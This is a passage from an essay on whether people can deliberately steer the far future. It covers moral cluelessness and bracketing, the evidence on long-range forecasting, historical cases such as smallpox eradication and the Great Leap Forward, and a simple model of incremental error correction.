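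Greaves explores the idea that neither of them should settle on one number. A person's beliefs would instead include every set of probabilities that their evidence allows, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. One act is then clearly better than another only if its expected value is higher on every set. In this example some reasonable estimates are positive and others negative, so neither option is clearly better.

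This is different from a tie. Greaves contrasts it with the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two equally good options. If one option were slightly better, the ass would choose that one. But if the act in the example were improved by a tenth of a percentage point, the range would become −0.9 to +2.1, and there would still be no verdict.

Greaves considers three rules for what people may do in this position. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so the person may either act or refrain. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so the person is in the wrong whatever they do. On a supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why people find such decisions so uncomfortable,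 because the other two rules give both options the same moral status, and people could simply pick one without further worry.

Requiring every estimate to agree gives the most extreme one a lot of influence. A range of −0.01 to +2 produces no verdict, just like a range of −2 to +2, although most people would much rather take the first gamble. If the lowest estimate rose from −0.01 to +0.01, the rule would favour the act. So the verdict depends heavily on which estimates count as reasonable, and nobody has a precise test for that.

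Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that cluelessness extends even to choices that look easy. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) restate his example with numbers. A donor can give either to the Against Malaria Foundation or to a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. But saving children may also increase the population, which could speed up economic growth and new technology, or use up resources and destabilise politics. The effect on future generations is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't.

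If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30 per cent, and the expected total is

1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

If the donor pays for nets, the chance p could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent, and the expected total is

10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p,

which ranges from 15 down to −60. The nets are the better choice only if p is below 36 per cent. The donor can't say whether it is, and so can't say which gift is better, though one saves a child's life and the other grants a wish.

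The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on how wide the range is. If p could be no higher than 35 per cent, the nets would be the better choice on every estimate. Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that the ranges are seldom wide enough to undermine longtermism. In their view, no reasonable estimate would imply that work on the risks from AI saves as little as one life per $100,000. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified, mainly because the work could backfire, but neither side can measure how wide the range should be.

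### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the co-authors of the paper on bracketing, argues that the problem goes deeper because people haven't even thought of many of the possible consequences. His essays became the subject of a competition in 2026, with a prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional critique or solution. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, the notice that launched the competition, break his argument into several premises:

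- To prefer one act to another for the good of everyone, a person needs some reason to think it has higher expected value in a broad sense. It isn't enough that the act seems good as a rule of thumb.
- People shouldn't represent the value of their acts by precise numbers.
- They also shouldn't force themselves to make a best guess when they understand the consequences only in very coarse terms.
- Their understanding of the consequences for the whole cosmos is that coarse, whether they use formal models or informal arguments.

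If all this is right, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

A forecaster can group all unknown possibilities into one category, "everything else", but then has to decide how likely that category is and how good or bad its contents are. Kollin and colleagues cite philosophers of science who have found no principled way to assign it a probability. Suppose someone has weighed every effect they can think of, and together these raise the chance of a good future by exactly half a percentage point. If the effects they haven't thought of could change that chance by anything from −1.5 to +1.5 points, the total change ranges from −1 to +2 points, so they still can't tell whether the overall effect is good or bad.

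In the discussion under the competition notice, DiGiovanni argued against assuming that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. When people discover a new consequence, he said, they should revise what they expect of the consequences they still haven't discovered, and this breaks the symmetry between good and bad. Arepo, a commenter, answered that people should revise their beliefs when they learn something, but until then they can count genuine unknowns as zero.

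Arepo's answer seems right for effects about which there is no evidence, but it is less convincing once people have a history of surprises to learn from. If most surprises from earlier technologies had been harmful, that would be a reason to expect harm from the next one. But people may notice unexpected harms more readily than unexpected benefits, in which case the history is misleading. These two reasons conflict and aren't symmetrical, so the unknown effects can produce complex cluelessness too.

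DiGiovanni's conclusion is very strong, however. Discussing Greaves's version of the problem, 80,000 Hours points out that thorough scepticism about consequences would leave people unable to say whether lying, cheating and murder are typically good or bad. Many readers will decide that one of the premises must be false, but they would still have to work out which one, and a good replacement might not restore much confidence about the far future.

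### Leaving out what nobody can judge

Kollin and colleagues propose that people should set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest, which they call bracketing. In Mogensen's example, nobody can tell which gift is better for future generations, so the donor leaves future generations out, compares the two children, and pays for the nets because 10 is more than 1.

They develop two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers the people affected one at a time, ignores everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and then adds up the effects on everyone else. This can lead to a bad choice, as in the following case with two options and an event whose probability nobody can estimate.

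| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, event occurs | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, event doesn't occur | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, event occurs | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, event doesn't occur | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option B is worth 20 whatever happens, and option A is worth only 11. But Ben is better off with A if the event occurs and with B if it doesn't, while the reverse is true for Cara. The donor can't say which option is better for Ben or for Cara, so ignores them both and chooses A for Ann's sake.

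Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing. The donor looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear, and chooses an option if it is better for at least one of these groups and no worse for the others. In the table, the largest such group is all three people. B is better for them as a group, so the donor chooses B.

Both versions can still produce rankings that go round in a circle. Suppose option A gives Ann 2 and Ben nothing. Option B gives Ann 1, and Ben's expected result could be anything from −10 to +10. Option C gives Ann nothing and Ben 5. Any comparison with B leaves out Ben's results, so Ann's results put A ahead of B and B ahead of C. But the comparison between A and C is clear and counts both people, so C wins by 5 to 2. Someone who followed these rankings one at a time might pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again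 and less money.

The proposed remedy is to choose a whole plan at the outset, after ruling out any plan that includes a choice ordinary expected-value reasoning would reject. This prevents the loss. But Kollin and colleagues suspect that their version of the remedy won't always require people to gather more information when they plainly should.

It is also hard to decide how to group those affected. Acts change who is born, so it can be hard to compare how the same future person fares under two options. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may be more suitable units than people. But suppose the regions are large, and the child with malaria is in the same one as the future generations. With the numbers from the donation example, that region's expected total is 5 if the donor grants the wish and anywhere from −60 to 15 if the donor pays for nets. Neither option is clearly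 better for the region, so the donor ignores it, including the child who might die, and grants the wish.

Smaller regions avoid this result, and Kollin and colleagues ask for a fine division. But in a fine division, an act might clearly benefit some parts of the far future and clearly harm others, with no clear net effect. Top-down bracketing may then give no verdict either.

When bracketing does favour an option, it is usually one that helps people soon, because people are generally most clueless about the far future. Kollin and colleagues see this as a direct challenge to longtermism. A donor would have a good reason to buy bednets, but only because they had left out the effects that matter most to anyone trying to steer civilisation.

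### Choosing anyway

Many people reply that best guesses are unavoidable. Someone has to decide whether to fund geoengineering research, and refusing to guess doesn't remove the decision. 80,000 Hours recommends being extremely humble about what anyone can know and then doing one's best to find the actions with the best long-term effects. Greaves describes a sceptic who goes further and denies that there is any special problem. The sceptic thinks a rational person somehow settles on a set of probabilities and then chooses the action with the highest expected value.

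In the discussion under the notice by Tremlett and Aldred, Arepo defended best guesses by arguing that every belief eventually rests on something nobody can justify further. Arepo also argued that precise estimates work well for short-term decisions, and that these don't differ in principle from long-term ones. DiGiovanni objected that choosing one precise probability over many others for no reason is arbitrary, and that a lack of alternatives isn't a positive argument for doing it.

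Nobody will be able to score today's guesses about the year 10,000 in time to improve them, which seems to be an important practical difference from weather forecasting. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, so over time they learn whose methods work. Greaves observes that most people choose jobs and decide whether to have children without a clear way to weigh the reasons, and aren't much troubled by it. But someone who takes the wrong job usually finds out and can often leave. People may be right to act on their best guesses about the far future, since they have to act on something, but that doesn't show that the guesses are better than chance, which reliable steering requires.

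Inaction also has unknown effects. A government that bans geoengineering research might leave its successors without a tool they badly need. Suppose acting changes the chance of a good future by between −1 and +2 percentage points compared with doing nothing. Then doing nothing changes it by between −2 and +1 points compared with acting. Greaves notes that some people delay giving to charity, or give less, because they want more confidence that their money will do good. They needn't believe that keeping the money would have better consequences, and complex cluelessness gives them no reason to think so.

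This removes an argument for leaving things alone without giving a reason to act. Acting usually takes money and effort, so a person who sees no reason on either side may reasonably do nothing. Many people also think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. Mogensen and MacAskill have argued that this belief leads to paralysis, because people who must avoid causing serious harm, but can't foresee the distant results of anything they do, would have to avoid doing anything. Friederich suggests that people aren't responsible for harms that follow only from a freak chain of events, which would weaken the argument. But this wouldn't excuse a researcher whose work on geoengineering predictably led governments to relax their emission cuts.

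Finally, some aims don't require judging the whole future. A health ministry can try to reduce malaria deaths over the next ten years, and a parent can look after a child, without asking how either will affect the distant future. DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to reasons based on an impartial comparison of all the consequences, so it doesn't undermine other reasons for pursuing these aims. But almost any moral view implies that saving two drowning children is better than saving one, other things being equal. One of the competition's judges wanted anyone who gave up impartial altruism to explain how they could make such comparisons without facing cluelessness again.

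People can also steer with limited aims. They might try to reduce the chance of a nuclear war in the next twenty years, and judge their success by that alone. They would need a separate argument that success would make the world better in the long run. They would still have to predict the effects of their policies over the twenty years. Cuts to nuclear stockpiles, for example, could make war more likely in that period.

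## What the record shows about foresight and deliberate change

Anyone who wants to prevent a nuclear war over the next twenty years has to judge what different policies will do over that time. Researchers have tested how well people predict events that far ahead in only a handful of small studies. The longest forecasts with stated probabilities that they have scored covered 25 years.

### Tetlock's experts

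In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts to put probabilities on future events, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same as a share of its budget. Each question listed every possible answer, so he could work out how a random guesser would do. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report that the experts did beat chance, contrary to the popular reading of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. But the experts struggled to beat educated people from other fields, and on several topics they also struggled to beat the simple rule of assuming that events will keep happening as often as they have in the past.

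Tetlock has also written that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that accuracy fell less than this suggests. The table converts Tetlock's scores into rough percentages. "Short" means one or two years and "long" usually means three to five.

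| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long | 14 points | 13% |

The experts could not predict very much even one or two years ahead. They kept most of that ability at five years, but at that range they did no better than the non-experts.

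Some people forecast better than this. In a later tournament that Tetlock helped to run, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50 per cent about half the time a year before a question closed. The best performers, known as superforecasters, did well above chance a year ahead and were about as accurate then as they were four months ahead.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few questions about the next 10 and 25 years, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation, estimated how likely various countries were to test nuclear weapons and declare that they had them. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated which countries' borders would change. Eleven of them specialised in nuclear proliferation and nine in border conflicts.

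Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score. If f is the probability a forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, the score for that forecast is

(f − x)².

Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. These are the averages at 25 years:

| Method | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always give the true overall rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
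| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Nobody in 1988 could have used the second method, because it relies on knowing how many changes there would be. The proliferation specialists still beat it easily. On average, they gave a probability of 72 per cent to the changes that occurred within 25 years and 9 per cent to those that didn't. According to a follow-up analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their advantage over non-specialists was larger for questions about the more distant future. The border specialists had no advantage.

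This is real but limited evidence of foresight. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, so the specialists' success consists largely of having identified those three countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they acknowledge that this meant "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Some of the 1997 forecasts are still open, and the last run until 2097. Specialists and non-specialists alike put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat at about 30 per cent within 50 years and about 40 per cent within 100.

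Steering also requires people to judge how much a treaty would change the odds of war. The change might be a single percentage point, while Tetlock's experts were typically off by about 15 points. If a forecaster makes the same error in estimating the odds with and without the treaty, the errors cancel and the estimated difference may still be right. None of these studies tested whether people can judge such differences decades ahead.

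### Forecasts about technology

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only two of nine possible factors, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related report from 2012, in which analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them.

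Fye's team reported statistical evidence that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. But it is hard to say what a random guess about technology would be. Tetlock could compare his experts with a guesser who picks one of three listed answers, but a forecast like "this device will exist by 1990" has no list to pick from. Muehlhauser doesn't find the Fye team's comparison convincing.

Other collections of forecasts give different impressions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, 33 years away. Judges rated fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communication (Albright, 2002, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*). Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies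 for a 20–30 year horizon*, rated the accuracy of 1990s predictions about military technology in 2020 as "quite high". These forecasts cover periods as long as Tetlock's or longer, but without stated probabilities we cannot tell whether the forecasters knew which of their predictions were less certain.

Muehlhauser studied records like these and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, somebody predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others are precise, but nobody kept the figures needed to check them. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, often had little reason to expect anyone to check their predictions, and could do well by predicting only the obvious.

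Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study, which also had problems. For example, a 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 who would be registered as employed in 1990 at 55.2 per cent. The actual figure was 58.5 per cent, which seems quite close. But the researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and they marked this one wrong because the figure had already reached 55 per cent in 1985. People who argue about long-range forecasting mostly rely on anecdotes, and Muehlhauser notes that both sides have plenty to choose from.

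### The newest results

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to estimate the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates.

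The tournament also included shorter-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Their record so far therefore gives little reason to trust one group's view of the distant future over the other's.

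Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. These forecasts looked less than three years ahead, yet they missed by more than the proliferation specialists did over 25 years. The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend at least as much on how fast the subject is changing as on how many years ahead the forecast looks. That is discouraging for anyone who expects the next few decades to settle the far future, since their reason for expecting it is that so much will be changing.

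People have sometimes changed the world on purpose without being able to forecast it well. Four large efforts, three broadly successful and one catastrophic, give some idea of what such success has required.

### Ending the British slave trade

In 1787 a committee in London set out to end Britain's part in the Atlantic slave trade. Its members attacked the trade rather than slavery itself, partly because they thought Parliament would find that easier to accept. They also hoped that planters would treat enslaved people less brutally if they could no longer buy replacements. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade. Parliament banned it in 1807, after nearly twenty years of defeats and delays, and the navy began to patrol the African coast.

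Britain had been the largest carrier of captives, and most of its traders soon left the business, but traders from other countries took roughly three million more people from Africa, mainly to Brazil and Cuba, before the trade died out in the 1860s. Slavery in most British colonies lasted until the 1830s, when Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. In parts of West Africa, merchants who could no longer sell captives overseas put more of them to work producing palm oil and other exports. Britain also used the campaign against the trade to justify intervening in Africa, as when it attacked Lagos in 1851 and annexed it ten years later.

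Historians have long argued about how much credit the campaigners deserve. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), held that the British sugar colonies were in decline and that economic interests were the main cause of abolition. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament abolished the slave trade, and many later historians agree with him on that. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, which is hard to explain by self-interest. But a moral campaign can matter a great deal and still depend on luck. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the movement grew out of the crisis over the American Revolution and might never have formed as it did without that crisis.

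### Eradicating smallpox

In 1959 the World Health Organization adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox, and in 1967 it began a much more intensive programme, when the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. An outbreak the following year, which probably came from a laboratory in Birmingham, killed a medical photographer.

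The first plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. In late 1966, health workers in eastern Nigeria didn't have enough vaccine for this, so they looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. The outbreaks stopped. The programme adopted the method elsewhere, and field workers reported cases often enough to show within weeks whether it was working.

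The smallpox vaccine killed perhaps one or two in every million people vaccinated for the first time. The historian Paul Greenough has documented how some teams in South Asia used intimidation and force in the final years of the eradication campaign. Eradication also ended routine vaccination, which left later generations without immunity and made the virus more dangerous as a weapon. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the campaign, went on to produce the virus by the tonne, according to Ken Alibek, who defected from its biological weapons programme.

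Hardly anyone doubts that the campaign eradicated smallpox. The disease had already disappeared from Europe and North America, but it was not about to disappear from the rest of the world on its own. Historians disagree more about who deserves the credit. Sanjoy Bhattacharya, in *Expunging Variola* (2006), gives much of it to Indian officials and local workers rather than the WHO's headquarters in Geneva. Smallpox was an unusually easy target because it has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognise, and one vaccination protects for years.

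### Protecting the ozone layer

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the main CFCs by half. They met regularly to review the evidence and soon turned the cut into a complete phase-out. Countries have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the controlled substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

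Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but do warm the climate. Over a century, a common one causes well over a thousand times as much warming as the same weight of carbon dioxide. CFCs cause even more, so the treaty has still slowed global warming, but rapid growth in HFCs would have offset part of that benefit. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over about thirty years, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Scientists also detected cheating through monitoring. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

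The treaty gets most of the credit, but it also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and that some of them could expect to profit from the substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett stresses in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to comply, so joining was in nearly every country's interest.

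### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government set out to industrialise China quickly and overtake Britain in steel production within fifteen years. It merged farms into huge communes, moved millions of farm workers into industry and had villagers melt down tools in backyard furnaces, which produced mostly useless metal. It also had people kill sparrows because they ate grain, although sparrows eat insects that damage crops too.

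During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report enormous harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, though the true figure was about 200 million, and it used such claims to decide how much grain to take from the countryside. By 1960 output had fallen by about 30 per cent. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began purging others who shared his doubts. Most estimates of the famine's death toll lie between 15 and 45 million.

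The Chinese government blamed the famine on bad weather. Historians still disagree about how much the weather contributed, but most place more of the blame on the government's policies. The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang attributed 61 per cent of the fall in grain output to two of these policies, moving resources out of farming and taking too much grain from the peasants. The famine may also have hastened the end of collective farming, which Mao had championed. Dali Yang argues in *Calamity and Reform in China* (1996) that the provinces hit hardest were quicker to abandon it two decades later.

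### What the successes had in common

| Effort | Measurable aim | Quick feedback | Freedom to report failure | Agreement among those who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Yes, for the law; less so for its results | Slow | Yes, in Britain | In Parliament by 1807; not among other slave-trading countries |
| Smallpox | Yes, no cases | Weeks | Mostly | Broad, including both superpowers |
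| Ozone layer | Yes, production of each gas | Years for the gases, decades for the ozone | Yes | Broad, after payments and trade rules |
| Great Leap Forward | Yes, tonnes of steel and grain | Yearly harvests, falsely reported | No | Obedience more than agreement |

Few efforts have had more precise targets than the Great Leap Forward, so a measurable aim doesn't explain why it failed and smallpox eradication succeeded. The targets may even have made things worse, since officials knew exactly which numbers to invent. It seems to matter more whether the people who measure the results can safely report bad ones. In China, an honest report could end a career. Indian officials sometimes hid smallpox outbreaks too, but the programme sent its own searchers from house to house and later paid rewards to members of the public who reported a case.

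Agreement between governments helps explain how far each success reached. Britain could stop its own ships by passing a law, but the Atlantic slave trade went on for another half-century because other governments hadn't agreed to end it or didn't enforce their promises. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of four features from everything else that differed between them. Smallpox was biologically easy to eradicate, CFCs had substitutes, and Mao had more personal power than anyone in the other three cases. Agreement may also be a result of a problem being easy, not a cause of it. The abolition campaign succeeded with fairly slow feedback, so quick results may help without being essential. Even so, the comparison is discouraging for long-run steering, because its final results come too late for anyone to report a failure. People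 may still be able to correct shorter-term mistakes along the way.

### Why such cases give no success rate

These four efforts, of which three might be counted as successes, are a poor guide to how often large efforts succeed, because they are famous for how they turned out and most large efforts are not famous at all. Suppose that 5 per cent of large efforts succeed, and that people remember half of the successes but only 2 per cent of the failures. Out of 1,000 efforts, they would remember 25 successes and 19 failures, and would conclude that 57 per cent succeed. Selective memory could also make success look rarer than it is. People remember disasters on the scale of the Great Leap Forward for generations, while a treaty that prevented a war might attract no notice.

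Researchers can avoid this problem when they have a full list that includes the failures, as Freitas-Groff did with referendums. Nobody has such a list of attempts to change the course of civilisation, or an agreed way to decide what would go on it. Even a narrower list, such as attempts to eradicate human diseases, is hard to score. People have tried to eradicate several but have succeeded only with smallpox. The World Health Organization gave up its global malaria eradication campaign in 1969, but the campaign had freed a number of countries from malaria and saved a great many lives. The success rate therefore depends on whether only eradication counts as success.

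The other difficulty is that nobody can see what would have happened without the effort. Scientists come closest with ozone, because they can model the atmosphere. A team led by Paul Newman calculated in 2009 that, without any regulation, the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. But the calculation assumes that CFC production would have grown by 3 per cent a year for decades, and people would surely have reacted before things got that bad. The treaty's true effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under some later, messier response, which no model of the atmosphere can predict.

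For politics there isn't even a model to argue about. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 per cent or a billion times smaller. At 5 per cent a year, the world would have had a 28 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years. Arms-control campaigners therefore can't tell from the absence of nuclear war alone whether they helped, whether their work was unnecessary, or whether everyone was lucky.

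Good results over decades also don't show that an effort will do good over millennia. Smallpox eradication has been an enormous benefit so far, but a deliberate release of the virus into a population without immunity could change that. Good effects may also be reversed. Parliament's ban on the slave trade has been in force for 219 years. A ban would have an 80 per cent chance of lasting that long if the chance of reversal were 0.1 per cent a year, and an 11 per cent chance if it were 1 per cent a year. The ban's survival so far favours the lower rate but doesn't rule out the higher one. Its chance of surviving another thousand years is 37 per cent at the lower rate and about 1 in 23,000 at the higher.

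## Correcting errors as they appear instead of forecasting far ahead

People who can see where they are going wrong may not need long-range forecasts. Suppose two ships cross 5,000 km of ocean with compasses that are both off by 2 degrees. The first captain sets a course, never checks it, and misses the harbour by about 175 km. The second works out the ship's position every 500 km and aims for the harbour again. Each new course is still off by 2 degrees, but the ship follows it for only 500 km, so it misses the harbour by about 17 km.

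The second captain had to know where the ship and the harbour were and be able to turn, but didn't need a better compass or a forecast of the winds.

### Popper and Lindblom

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for governing a society this way. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he blamed totalitarianism partly on "historicism", the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his shortest argument against it. What people know affects what happens in society. Nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could would already have it. So nobody can predict the future of society.

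That conclusion is too strong if it covers every kind of forecast. A doctor can reasonably expect a better malaria vaccine within twenty years without knowing what will be in it, and Tetlock's specialists had some success in predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. But the argument counts against claims to know the whole course of history in advance.

Popper's alternative was "piecemeal engineering". In a passage that Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes, he describes a reformer who makes small adjustments, compares expected and actual results, and avoids any reform so complex that nobody could tell what caused what. A government that changes five policies at once has tried only one of the 32 possible combinations of those changes, so if things get worse, it won't know which change to reverse.

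Popper also had a political reason. *The Politics of Democracy* quotes him as writing that a blueprint for a whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". He thought such rulers would have to suppress complaints, and so would lose the information they needed to see that the plan was failing. Something like this happened in the Great Leap Forward.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials work in small steps and are mostly right to do so. In the textbook method, an official ranks all the goals, studies every option and picks the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem. People often don't know how much inflation they would accept to reduce unemployment until they face a particular choice, and nobody can trace all the consequences of every option. So officials compare a few policies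 that differ slightly from the present one. They only have to predict the effects of the difference, and if they get it wrong, the next step can undo it. If an agency overlooks a harm, a group that suffers from it will probably object.

The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that adjusting policy in small steps works only if present policy is tolerable and neither the problem nor the available remedies are changing much. Lindblom later answered that a quick series of small steps can change a society more than an occasional large one. He was right, since growth of 3 per cent a year doubles a quantity in 24 years. But small steps don't help with a completely new problem, because there is no present policy to adjust.

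### Twenty random steps

A simple model shows how much correction can achieve without any forecasting. A quantity starts on target, and at each step chance moves it 1 unit up or down with equal probability. Before each move, somebody removes a fraction k of whatever error they see:

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₙ + εₙ,

where xₙ is the distance from the target after n steps and εₙ is the random move. The average squared distance, Vₙ, then follows

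Vₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)²Vₙ + 1.

With no correction, V₂₀ = 20, so the typical distance after 20 steps is √20, or about 4.5. If each correction removes a tenth of the error (k = 0.1), V₂₀ = (1 − 0.81²⁰)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.2, and the typical distance is about 2.3. If each correction goes in the wrong direction and adds a tenth of the error, V₂₀ = (1.21²⁰ − 1)/(1.21 − 1) ≈ 211, and the typical distance is about 14.5.

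The benefit of correction grows with time. After 2,000 steps, the typical distance is about 45 without correction and still 2.3 with it, even though nobody predicted any of the moves.

The table adds some common faults.

| Method | Typical distance after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4.5 |
| Remove a tenth of the error each step | 2.3 |
| The same, using information five steps old | 3.0 |
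| The same, with random measurement errors of typical size 5 | 2.5 |
| The same, with random measurement errors of typical size 20 | 5.1 |
| The same, aiming 10 units away from the true target | 9.1 |
| Add a tenth of the error each step | 14.5 |

Delay does moderate harm here because the correction is gentle. It is more dangerous when people react strongly. Suppose an error of 10 appears, and at each step somebody subtracts the whole of the previous step's error. The error then cycles forever through 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on, like the temperature of a shower when someone keeps turning the tap before the last change has reached the water. If they subtract a tenth of the previous step's error instead, the error shrinks smoothly towards zero despite the same delay.

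Random measurement errors partly cancel out over many steps, though very large ones make correction worse than doing nothing. A constant error never cancels, so someone who is wrong about the target by 10 units will steadily move the quantity to the wrong place. After 20 steps, it will typically be twice as far from the true target as if they had left it alone.

Correcting in the wrong direction does the most damage. Someone who has to choose a direction once and keep to it would need to be about 82 per cent sure it was right before correcting gave a smaller typical distance, on average, than doing nothing. But someone who can see the distance growing can reverse after a few steps. Finding out quickly whether a policy is working may therefore matter more than being right about it at the start.

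### What correction needs

People can correct an error only if they can see it, have enough time and power to respond before the damage is done, and have a way to reverse what has happened. The governments behind the Montreal Protocol met all of these conditions to a useful degree.

Each condition can fail separately. Smokers usually got lung cancer decades after they started smoking, so for a long time few people saw the connection. If cases of a new infection double every three days, a government that waits two weeks faces an outbreak about 25 times as large. People on a low-lying island can see the sea rising and have plenty of time to respond, but they can't make other countries cut their emissions. Conservationists who learn that a species needed a certain forest can replant the forest, but the species may already be extinct.

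Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers of defence against a catastrophe: preventing it, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive. Only the second layer is correction in the ordinary sense. If each layer independently failed one time in ten, one potential catastrophe in a thousand would get through all three. If catastrophes developed too fast for anyone to respond, one in a hundred would get through.

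### Errors that nobody corrects

Trial and error is a bad way to handle extinction risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. People also can't estimate how likely extinction is by counting earlier cases, since no living species has gone extinct before. If each new experiment had a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them, however much people learned from each one.

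In lock-in, people may see an error clearly and still be unable to correct it. For example, the subjects of a dictatorship that nothing can overthrow might know exactly what is wrong with it.

Errors of value are different because a society can make them for centuries while its corrections appear to work. A prosperous slave society might be improving every year by its own standards. Like the person in the model who aims 10 units away from the true target, it would only hit the wrong target more precisely if it measured wealth or public order better. Popper wanted reformers to attack the greatest and most visible evils rather than pursue an ideal. That is good advice for famine, which almost everyone recognises as an evil. It wouldn't have helped much with slavery where people saw the suffering every day and didn't think it was wrong, and it may not help with farmed animals now.

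### Collingridge's dilemma

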